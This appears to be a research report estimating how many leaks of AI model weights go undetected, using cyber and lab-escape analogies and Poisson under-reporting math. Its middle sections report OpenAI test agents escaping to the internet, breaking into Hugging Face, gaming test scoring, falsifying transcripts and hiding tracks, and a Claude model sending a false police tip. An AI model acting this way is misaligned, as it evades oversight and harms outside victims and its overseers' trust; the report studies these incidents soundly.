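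Sometimes the owner learns of a break-in but still can't tell what the intruder copied. Beginning in 2019, Russia's foreign intelligence service infiltrated SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software many American agencies used to manage their networks, and hid a back door in the software's updates. The GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the company's estimates that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update and that the intruders went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, puts the number of organisations at more than 200, so even the list of victims is uncertain. But he says investigators know far more about which networks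 the intruders entered than about what they copied. An AI developer in that position would know that someone had entered its network but might not know whether they had taken the model's weights.

### When copies do leave traces

A computer can record every time someone opens or transfers a file, but a pathogen carries no record of who handled it. The closest equivalent in a laboratory is a log of who entered a room, which wouldn't show that someone left with a few bacteria on a swab.

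Goldman Sachs caught Aleynikov through records of this kind. *The People v. Sergey Aleynikov*, Fahey's opinion for New York's highest court, recounts that the bank's security staff found two unauthorised transfers in late June 2009, within a few weeks of the copying. Aleynikov had deleted the copying commands from his computer's history, but the bank's network had kept a backup. The FBI arrested him on 3 July. The transfers totalled about 18 megabytes. The CIA lost at least roughly 10,000 times as much and noticed nothing. In these two cases the quality of the records mattered more than the size of the theft, though two cases can't establish a rule.

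Records also have to last until someone checks them. Officials told the GAO that some of the agencies responding to the SolarWinds intrusion kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. The intruders had been in the networks for months before anyone detected them, so some of the evidence may have been gone by the time investigators looked for it.

A thief also needs hardware, and buying or renting many AI chips can attract attention, but the number needed depends on the model and how it is used. Serving one of the largest models to millions of people takes an enormous number of chips. Running Llama 3.3 70B for a small team takes far fewer, since two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold its weights. A government or company that already owns a data centre also has an innocent explanation for its chips. The need for hardware therefore hinders public use more than private use,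 which is already harder to detect.

A copy becomes much easier to detect once the thief uses it against other people's systems. A model that breaks into outside computers, as OpenAI's test models did at Hugging Face, can leave records that its operator doesn't control. But those records may show the attack without showing that the attacker used a stolen model.

A copy of another American hacking tool was in use for years before anyone showed publicly that it was a copy. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) traces a tool used by a Chinese hacking group to an original by the Equation Group, which many researchers believe is a unit of the US National Security Agency. The Chinese group had obtained the original files and built its own version in 2014, and was using it by 2015. In early 2017 the security team at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, caught the tool and reported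 it to Microsoft, which in March fixed the flaw the tool exploited. Microsoft attributed the tool to the Chinese group, and Itkin and Cohen first showed publicly in 2021 that it was copied from the Equation Group's.

They could do so because a third group, the Shadow Brokers, had put the American originals online in April 2017. Attackers using the copy had left traces that a good security team could find, but outsiders had nothing to compare them with until then. Anyone but the developer would have the same problem with an unpublished research model.

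A copied model is likely to go unnoticed when the owner records access poorly and the thief uses the copy in private. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner's records have a 10% chance of exposing the copying and that later use independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that the theft stays hidden is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. If better records raise their chance of exposing the copying to 90%, the chance that the theft stays hidden falls to 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If the thief posts the weights under the model's own name, someone will probably discover the theft however poor the records are.

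The table compares an infection with three situations a stolen copy may be in. A copy can move between these situations, for example when a thief who has used a model privately for a year posts it.

| | Possible traces | Who could notice | Why it may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that has infected someone | Illness, antibodies, further cases, mutations | Patients, doctors, the laboratory | Mild or no symptoms, or a disease that is common anyway |
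| Copy stored or used in private | Records of access and transfer | The owner | Missing, deleted or unread records |
| Copy posted publicly | The file itself and the model's answers | The owner and anyone who downloads it | Nobody recognises the model |
| Copy acting on outside systems | Records on the victims' computers | Victims and security firms | Nobody connects the attack with a stolen model |

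## How did the known leaks and escapes of AI models come to light?

The public learned of the two best-documented leaks of AI weights, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral that became known as miqu in 2024, because somebody posted the files online. As far as anyone has shown, no weights leaked when OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, but that break-in is also worth studying because OpenAI has published a day-by-day account of what its staff noticed and missed.

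### LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

The files were easy to identify because they circulated under the model's own name and anyone with the hardware could run them. The leak would have been just as public if Meta had said nothing. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company did not deny the leak and said only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". It also seems to have been asking websites to remove copies, and one takedown notice called a copy an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties".

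The download also contained a clue to the leaker's identity. The AI researcher Shawn Presser, who writes online as shawwn (2023), was partway through downloading the files when he found a working link to Meta's own servers among them. He concluded that Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had included it by accident. Presser told other people about it, and Meta switched it off within two hours. He thought Meta could identify the leaker by looking up the link in its records of approved applicants. He was guessing about how Meta's system worked, but a personal link would point to one applicant, which an exact copy of the weights can't do.

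Meta's download records alone could hardly have revealed the leak. If Presser was right, an approved researcher downloaded the model, and the record of that download looked like all the others. The unauthorised copying happened afterwards, on a computer that Meta didn't monitor. If the researcher had passed the files to a few friends instead of posting them, Meta would probably have had no trace to find. Other approved researchers may have done that, and nobody can tell how many.

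### Miqu and its watermark

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day. According to the model's page, its prompt format, the layout for entering questions, was the same as Mistral's. Users found the model surprisingly good, and VentureBeat reports that it came close to GPT-4, the leading model of the time, on one benchmark. A machine learning scientist wondered publicly whether "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model whose weights had been stored less precisely so that it could run on cheaper hardware.

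Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. A watermark is a signal that a developer puts into a model to recognise copies later.

The watermark doesn't seem to have contributed to the discovery. Users had already connected the model with Mistral by its name and prompt format when Mensch mentioned the watermark. The watermark may have helped Mistral work out which customer the copy came from, but Mensch didn't say how he knew. The customer could have admitted the leak, or Mistral could have given that version to very few companies. Two users discussed the watermark on the model's page, in *Might consider attribution*, but neither claimed to have detected it. One asked whether quantising the model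 had got round the watermark, and the other replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantised.

If Mistral had kept quiet, people would still have noticed miqu, but they might never have known that it was a leak. Some users suspected that Mistral had posted it deliberately, which would have made it a publication. The suspicion was reasonable because the company had first released its previous model, Mixtral, through a bare download link, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* points out. Outsiders couldn't tell from the files whether the release was deliberate, so the case counts as a confirmed leak mainly because Mensch said it was one.

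The posting also doesn't show when the file left the customer's control. According to Mensch, the main part of training ended the day Mistral released another model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The employee could therefore have taken the copy up to four months before posting it, without anyone outside noticing.

No developer appears to have confirmed a leak of model weights in 2025 or 2026. Companies have lost other things, such as the four private collections of source code that OpenAI's agents downloaded from Hugging Face. Stolen code may help an intruder break into a company's systems, but it doesn't let anyone run the company's models, so a count of leaked models should leave such cases out.

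### OpenAI's agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, each working on a task by itself over many steps, and intended to keep them off the internet. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on what happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and left messages for one another | One internal team saw both |
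| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff traced it to a security test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that someone had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Agents regained access to the internet | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Learned of it as outsiders |
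| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began to investigate, but saw no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence | Realised that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack was flagged by a system that used a language model to sort through the company's security records. Staff then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They could see that AI agents had carried it out, but they didn't know whose. The agents might have been running on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on one that anybody could download.

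OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 19 July, OpenAI's own alert went off because agents had been interfering with its internal systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off.

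The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI almost by accident. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own, but it had not done so when it published its disclosure on 16 July.

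OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access, and the link with Hugging Face came nine days after the break-in began. Counting from late May, when agents first reached the internet, the delay was nearly eight weeks. A team had already seen the unauthorised access in May, and responders had looked at related activity in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts these among several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on. OpenAI concedes that people who knew about the agents' messages had not made their significance clear to those in charge of the July response.

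OpenAI now runs an automated monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had also been using hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring, which makes this attack easier to catch than a new one.

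The agents were also easy to notice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Earlier activity had been heavy enough to knock out an internal service. A person who copied one file of model weights once would leave much less for a monitoring system to detect.

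### The checkpoint found on 29 July

By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, and it had locked away the weights. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model. The next day, it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that was still running but received little traffic. It had identified this checkpoint only after the first shutdowns.

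The checkpoint was on OpenAI's own systems, so this was not a leak, and OpenAI doesn't link it to any harm. But the company was already making the most thorough search it had reason to make, with help from outside security experts, and it still took six more days to deal with a little-used copy in its own research environment. Such a search would not reach a copy on a stranger's server.

### Did a copy of the weights leave?

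The agents had internet access for days, so one could in principle have copied its own weights to a computer elsewhere. An online essay, *…but have the weights left the server?*, calls on the public to demand evidence from OpenAI that this didn't happen, and to make the same demand after every such escape. The essay concedes that a copy "doesn't seem all that likely", but argues that a safety-critical industry shouldn't ask outsiders to take this on trust and that independent experts should be able to check the logs.

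The known facts make it unlikely that the agents copied their own weights. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could trick the scoring system, and copying their weights would not have helped with that. The size of the weights would also have been an obstacle. The most capable models take up terabytes, and one of the larger files that OpenAI reports the agents downloading was only 731 megabytes.

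Another objection, made in a comment on the essay, is that anyone whose computer had enough memory to run such a model would probably notice that something was using it. This is a fair point about a model running secretly on someone else's machine, but it doesn't apply to a file in storage or to a person who finds the file and chooses to run it.

The agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July and, according to Axios, read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The cluster supported the virtual machines in which the agents worked, and OpenAI doesn't necessarily keep its weights there. So the access was serious, but it isn't evidence that anyone or anything copied a model.

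OpenAI has answered the question only indirectly. It has described how it quarantined the model's weights and promised to control access to weights more tightly. These measures protect the copies OpenAI still holds but would not affect a copy that had already left. Neither its July disclosure nor its August summary mentions a search for copies outside the company or explains how OpenAI ruled them out.

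METR's investigation can't settle the matter either. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside its scope. Three investigators spent six days at the company and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately receive. If that is right, those logs are better evidence than the transcripts, but outsiders haven't been able to examine them.

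Some politicians have asked for that access. Representative Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's reply of 31 August insufficient because the company had not released its logs. In an earlier letter, the office had asked roughly how often the models involved, or others in the same family, had reached the internet without permission. The answer would show how many opportunities the models had to send out a copy, but not whether any of them did so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents.

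### Incidents found by looking back

OpenAI found more intrusions once it knew what to look for. By 28 July, its review had found four accounts on four other services that its agents had entered during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts that agents had entered during other tests. OpenAI began this review because of an attack that another company had already made public. Otherwise, the smaller intrusions might have stayed unread in the records.

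Outsiders have also found traces. According to Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), researchers discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over a website and used it to communicate for weeks. The researchers also found that the agents had used tools to hide their tracks, so they could have been much harder to trace if they hadn't named their developer.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four of these cases, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. The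 timing suggests that OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, since several companies are unlikely to have found such problems independently in the same few weeks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added cases in which its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). That delay includes the time Anthropic took to report the tip, so Anthropic may have found it in somewhat less than two months.

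The police had the tip, but it had been marked as spam. Even an officer who read it would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's test. Hugging Face recognised that it was under attack but needed the developer's help to explain it, while the Philadelphia police apparently didn't know there was anything to explain. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam folder.

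### Who is missing from the known cases

Searches of past records have so far revealed the actions of running models. Those models ran on their developers' own machines, where each action could leave a record, and many of them also left something on an outside website. But the developers of LLaMA and miqu may have had no record of the unauthorised copying, because the leakers apparently started from copies that they or their employers were allowed to have. The public learned of both leaks because the leakers posted the files.

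This fits Banerjee's argument that known thefts will over-represent people who want publicity, but can't confirm it. The list of known cases could look the same whether half of all thieves kept their copies private or nine in ten did.

A deliberately misaligned research model might go unnoticed even if someone posted it. Users took an interest in miqu because it performed so well. A research model built on a public one, like those in *AuditBench*, would probably perform much like the original, and many people post their own versions of public models on Hugging Face. Unless the leaker said what it was, testers would have no particular reason to examine it closely.

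A thief who posts nothing and attacks nobody therefore goes undetected unless someone looks for the theft. Even a search may miss a research partner who receives a model and passes it on, because the developer's own records can still look normal.

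## How far do missed leaks lower an estimated leak rate?

Missed leaks lower an estimated leak rate in proportion to the share missed. If one leak in five becomes known, the number of known leaks per year is on average a fifth of the true number, and multiplying by five corrects for this. But a count of known leaks can't show whether the right multiplier is two, five or fifty. The multiplier also differs between kinds of leak and changes over time, which can make a steady leak rate appear to rise or fall.

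### What known leaks per year measure

Statisticians often describe rare, unconnected accidents as a Poisson process. In this model, leaks occur at an average rate λ, and one leak doesn't change the chance of another. The expected number of leaks over *T* units of time is λ*T*, and the actual number varies around it by chance. A convenient unit for AI models is the developer-year, which is one developer guarding its weights for one year. Ten developers over ten years make 100 developer-years.

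Now assume that the person counting learns of each leak with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of known leaks is then also Poisson, but with mean λ*pT* (a standard result set out by Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*). To see why, divide the period into minutes. The chance of a leak in any one minute is tiny, and the chance of a leak that becomes known is *p* times as large. So the known leaks form a Poisson process of their own, with rate λ*p*, and the chance of exactly *k* known leaks is:

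P(*k* known leaks) = e^(−λ*pT*) × (λ*pT*)^*k* / *k*!

Dividing the number of known leaks by the number of years therefore estimates λ*p* rather than the true leak rate λ. More years of data make the estimate of λ*p* more precise but bring it no closer to λ.

In an invented example, two known leaks in 100 developer-years give an observed rate of 0.02 per developer-year. If *p* is 0.2, the corrected rate is 2 / (100 × 0.2) = 0.10, which implies about ten leaks, eight of them hidden. With only two known leaks, chance matters a great deal. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives a 95% interval of 0.2422 to 7.2247 for the mean when the observed count is two. Dividing both ends by 100 × 0.2 gives a leak rate between about 0.012 and 0.36 per developer-year. Leaving out *p* would give an interval of 0.0024 to 0.072, which excludes the corrected estimate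 of 0.10.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of *p*. The last column is for a record with no known leaks at all.

| Detection probability *p* | Rate, 2 known leaks | 95% interval, 2 known leaks | 95% upper bound, no known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0024 to 0.072 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0048 to 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.012 to 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.048 to 1.4 | 0.60 |

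Each row treats *p* as known exactly. If *p* were known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.5, the plausible leak rates would run from about 0.005 to 1.4 a year, a nearly 300-fold range.

### Why the count can't reveal *p*

Two known leaks could mean that two leaks occurred and both became known, that ten occurred and one in five became known, or that 40 occurred and one in twenty did. The count alone can't distinguish these cases, because the formula contains only the product of λ and *p*. If the expected number of known leaks is two, the chance of seeing none is 13.5% and of seeing exactly two is 27.1% in all three cases. As Brennan and colleagues point out, one can always fit the data by assuming that *p* is 1 and nothing is hidden.

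For some diseases, researchers have estimated reporting probabilities from a long series of case counts. Their method assumes that the true number of cases in one period depends in a particular way on the number in the period before. But *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018) shows that the reporting probability can't be determined if this assumption is relaxed. In the simple Poisson model, the true counts in different periods are independent, so there is no such dependence to use.

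An analyst could also try to separate λ from *p* by using characteristics that affect them differently. For example, the value of a developer's models might predict how often thieves succeed, and the quality of its logs might predict how often anyone notices. Brennan and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, running each simulation 5,000 times with 50 observations. One characteristic determined the true rate and another the chance of reporting. The estimates varied too much for an analyst to tell reliably whether the second characteristic made reporting more or less likely, however strong its real effect was. An analyst with two or three known leaks of AI weights would have far less data.

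*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) finds the same ambiguity whenever no observation is completely reported. Information about *p* must then come from outside the count, such as from tests of a developer's monitoring.

### When nobody knows of any leaks

If there are no known leaks, dividing by *p* still gives an estimate of zero. A more useful figure is the highest leak rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of no known leaks. That chance is e^(−λ*pT*), which falls to 5% when λ*pT* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/(*pT*).

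With 100 developer-years and perfect detection, the bound is 3/100, or 0.03 leaks a year. With *p* = 0.2 it rises to 3/(100 × 0.2) = 0.15. At that rate one would expect 15 leaks over the period, three of them known, and there would still be a 5% chance that none was. (The McMaster interval for a count of zero ends at 3.69 instead of 3, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. It would give 0.18.)

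Ecologists face this problem when they search for dead birds and bats under wind turbines. A carcass may fall outside the search area, a scavenger may take it, or the searchers may miss it. Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*, combined the number of carcasses found with an estimate of the chance of finding one. They applied the method to a wind farm where scheduled searches had found no dead birds of prey. When the chance of finding a carcass was below about 0.15, their upper bound clearly depended on what they had assumed, before the search, about the number of deaths. Above about 0.45, that assumption hardly mattered. These thresholds may not apply exactly to leaks, but the invented five-step example at the start of this report had a *p* of only 0.12. With a *p* that low, an estimate based on a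 clean record depends heavily on the analyst's prior beliefs.

The bound also depends on the assumption that each leak is detected independently of the others, which could easily be wrong. Several developers might use the same monitoring tool with the same blind spot. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the tool works and every leak becomes known, and an 80% chance that none does. The detection probability for any single leak is still 0.2, and the average number of known leaks is still λ*pT*. But the chance of an empty record is at least 80% no matter how many leaks occur, so an empty record can't give a 95% upper bound on the leak rate.

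When a laboratory reports no leaks, it is hard to tell whether it had none. American laboratories that hold select agents, the most tightly controlled pathogens, must report any theft, loss or release. From 2013 to 2015, 201 of 275 registered institutions reported nothing. The CDC worried that some were under-reporting and asked the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) to look into it. Its report, *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), surveyed 21 institutions.

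Ten of the 21 institutions had reported events in those three years, about four each. If all 21 had shared the same rate of reported events, a Poisson model would predict about three institutions with no reports, but there were 11. So the institutions must have differed, either in how often things went wrong or in how often they reported them. HHS OIG found that the seven institutions that had never reported an event had three laboratories on average, compared with nine at the others, so they probably had fewer accidents to report. It found no evidence of under-reporting, but it relied on the institutions' own answers, which it didn't verify, and on the absence of CDC citations against any of the seven for failing to report. Eight of the 21 said fear of negative consequences was or could be an obstacle to reporting.

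### When some leaks are much easier to find

The probability that a leak becomes known, *p*, can differ greatly between kinds of leak, and using a single value hides this. Suppose there are ten thefts of model weights, and the thieves post the weights publicly in three cases and keep them private in seven. Every public posting becomes known (*p* = 1), while each private theft has a 5% chance of becoming known. The expected number of known leaks is 3 + 7 × 0.05 = 3.35. Public postings make up about 90% of that number, but only 30% of all the leaks.

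Estimating *p* from the known leaks would give a total that is far too low. Known leaks have an average detection probability of about 0.9, and dividing 3.35 by 0.9 gives 3.7 leaks instead of ten. Dividing the number of known leaks of each kind by that kind's detection probability gives the correct total, 3/1 + 0.35/0.05 = 10, but only on average. There is a 70% chance that none of the seven private thefts becomes known, and the corrected total is then three. If one becomes known, it counts as 20 leaks and the total is 23.

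The share of thieves who post the file can also change. If only one of the next ten thieves posts it, the expected number of known leaks falls from 3.35 to 1.45. Leaks would appear to have more than halved, even though there were just as many thieves and fewer of them had posted the file.

Reporting rules can have a similar effect on what a record contains. *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares the data breaches that different American states publish. Washington requires a report to its attorney general only if a breach affects more than 500 residents, while Indiana requires one for any breach that affects its residents. Breaches affecting more than 500 residents make up 90% of Washington's published list and 7% of Indiana's. Because the rules differ, these percentages don't show that Indiana's companies suffer mostly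 small breaches and Washington's mostly large ones.

### Leaks that have not surfaced yet

Some leaks are missing from a count only because it is too early. Take a constant leak rate and discovery delays that average two years, and assume that each undiscovered leak is equally likely to surface in any given month. A leak that happened *a* years ago has then come to light with probability 1 − e^(−*a*/2). Averaging over a five-year window gives:

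Share found so far = 1 − (2/5) × (1 − e^(−5/2)) ≈ 0.63

So after five years, people have found about 63% of the leaks from that period that anyone will ever find. Most of the missing leaks are recent: people have found 89% of the discoverable leaks from the first year, but only 21% of those from the last. A plot of known leaks by the year they occurred would show a drop of three quarters, even though the leak rate never changed.

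This undercount is in addition to the leaks that nobody will ever find. If 20% of leaks eventually become known, only about 12.7% are known at the end of the five years. Two known leaks in 100 developer-years would then imply a rate of about 0.16 leaks per developer-year instead of 0.10.

Insurers have long had to estimate claims for past events that nobody has reported yet. A common method, the chain ladder, groups past claims by when the event happened and how long the report took. It then uses the delays for older events to estimate how many reports are still to come for recent ones. This works if the delays stay the same, but for data breaches they have grown longer. Across the eight states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, the share of breaches reported in the same quarter in which they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. If an insurer received 30 reports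 for the latest quarter and still assumed a 30% share, it would estimate 100 breaches in total, whereas a 15% share would imply 200.

Even a perfect version of this method covers only breaches that someone eventually reports. It also needs hundreds of cases, and there aren't that many known leaks of AI weights. And because the AI record is so short, the average known delay before discovery is too low, since a leak that takes ten years to discover can't be in the record yet.

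### Better detection can look like more leaks

If *p* rises, the number of known leaks rises even when the true number doesn't. American laboratories sent the CDC 16 reports of possible thefts, losses and releases in 2004 and 269 in 2010. According to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), the CDC officials who analysed the reports thought the increase probably reflected better outreach and education about the reporting rules. That explanation is plausible because laboratories are unlikely to have become 17 times as careless in six years, but the reports alone can't prove it.

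A change in what counts as an incident can have the same effect. At the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, the incident rate in the highest-security laboratories rose from 0.054% of entries in 2010 to 0.261% in 2011. CIDRAP News explains that the institute had begun recording pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves, partly to find out which gloves performed poorly. Possible exposures in those laboratories fell from three to one.

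New laws can change *p* quickly. Avanzi and colleagues recount that notifications of data breaches in Australia rose by 712% in the first year of mandatory reporting, to about eight times the number in the last year of the voluntary scheme. If the number of notifiable breaches was about the same in both years, the voluntary scheme captured at most about 12% of them, and less if the mandatory scheme missed some.

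This makes it hard to judge whether a security reform has worked, because the same reform often prevents leaks and reveals more of those that still occur. Say a group of developers has ten leaks a year and one in ten becomes known. They then install better access controls and better logs, which halve the number of leaks and triple the chance that each one becomes known. Known leaks rise by half, from 1 a year to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, even though the reform prevented half of all leaks.

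### Counts that are too high

Some errors raise the count of leaks. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as having leaked, but Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems. Unauthorised access doesn't necessarily mean that anyone copied the weights, so the case doesn't belong in a count of leaked weights without further evidence.

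Criminals also have a reason to invent or exaggerate thefts. SecurityWeek reported that a seller offered login details for OpenAI accounts on BreachForums, a website where hackers trade stolen data. The security firm Kela found that the details came from more than a dozen sources and appeared to be part of a larger collection gathered by malware. SecurityWeek also reported that hackers' claims on the forum often turn out to be false or exaggerated.

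Even honest reports can give a misleading count of escapes. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees the American laboratories, received nine reports of lost pathogens or toxins. The laboratory recovered the material in one case, and the other eight reports turned out to be record-keeping problems. The programme also received 273 reports of releases, a category that includes exposures of staff at work, and none led to illness. Counting every report as an escape would give 282 for the year, while counting only illnesses would give zero. The true number could be above zero, since infection can occur without illness, but it is surely much closer to zero than to 282.

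Whether two reports count as duplicates depends partly on how a breach is defined. In 2017 hackers broke into a hotel booking system run by the travel company Sabre. Avanzi and colleagues found that one widely used database recorded this as a single breach, while the states' lists contained a separate breach for each affected company that had reported it. They prefer the longer list because each company could make its own insurance claim. For a leak rate the single entry makes more sense, just as a stolen model reposted a thousand times is still one leak. But duplicates are still useful, because the number of repeat reports can help to estimate the chance of reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses them this way for problems that city residents report.

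The correction for missed leaks also multiplies any false entries on the list, so the two errors do not simply cancel out. If false entries join the list at a rate of φ a year, the observed rate is λ*p* + φ, and dividing by *p* gives λ + φ/*p*. With *p* = 0.2, each false entry adds five imaginary leaks to the estimate. In the example of two known leaks, discovering that one was a false claim would cut the corrected rate from 0.10 to 0.05.

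Analysts should therefore remove false entries before correcting for missed leaks. They can often do this because a reported leak gives investigators something to check, which a hidden leak does not. Overcounting is a serious problem for a list compiled from headlines, but for a short list of well-investigated cases, missed leaks are likely to be the larger source of error.

### Comparing pathogens with AI weights

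A comparison of two observed rates is fair only if the detection probabilities match. Otherwise the ratio of true rates has to be worked out as follows:

True ratio of pathogen to weight leaks = observed ratio × (*p* for weights / *p* for pathogens)

Suppose there are four known escapes in 100 laboratory-years and, as before, two known leaks in 100 developer-years. Pathogens then appear to leak twice as often as weights. But if *p* is perhaps 0.8 for a pathogen like SARS and 0.2 for weights, the true ratio of pathogen escapes to weight leaks is 2 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.5, so weights would actually leak twice as often as pathogens.

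Pathogens can also need the larger correction. In the Belgian survey of laboratory infections, only 3% or 4% of the infections that staff knew about had become public. With *p* = 0.04 for mild infections like those and the same 0.2 for weights, the true ratio is ten to one, so pathogens would leak even more often than recorded leaks indicate. Which correction is larger depends on which pathogens are counted and how many thieves publish what they steal.

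Chance alone could also produce a difference of this size. If the true rates and detection probabilities were equal, at least four of the six known leaks would still involve pathogens about a third of the time.

Finally, calculating a leak rate requires a denominator, such as the number of workers or developer-years. The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024 and 8,902 people approved to handle the pathogens and toxins. CDC officials used an earlier, approximate count of such workers to calculate a rate of 1.6 known infections per 10,000 workers a year. No comparable public register exists for developers that hold unpublished models, let alone deliberately misaligned ones. If an analyst assumed 100 developer-years but only 50 involved a deliberately misaligned model, the estimated leak rate for those models would be half what it should be, even if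 the value of *p* were correct.

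## How large is the hidden share of cyber incidents where it has been measured?

Published estimates of the hidden share of cyber incidents range from roughly 40% to more than 99%, partly because they count different things: American data breaches, ransomware attacks on Dutch companies, and online crime (mostly fraud) against Swiss companies. Nobody appears to have made a comparable estimate for stolen AI weights. Most available methods work best for incidents that the victim knew about and kept quiet. They reveal much less about incidents that nobody noticed, which matter most for weights.

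### Intrusions that somebody found

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins for other organisations. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers its investigations in 2025. In 52% of cases, the victim found the first evidence of the intrusion itself. The attacker alerted the victim in 14% of cases, and other outsiders did so in 34%.

Attackers often announce ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because they can't collect a ransom in secret. The attacker was the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Ransomware made up 13% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), so it explains only about six of the 14 percentage points. Many of the other announcements probably came from thieves demanding money not to publish stolen data.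 A thief who wants to keep using a stolen model in private would not announce the theft.

Mandiant can only investigate intrusions that someone has found, so none of these percentages is a detection probability. Suppose 100 intrusions are discovered, 52 of them by the victims, and another 100 stay hidden. The victims have then found 26% of all intrusions, not 52%. Mandiant's figures also leave out intrusions that companies handled alone or with another firm's help.

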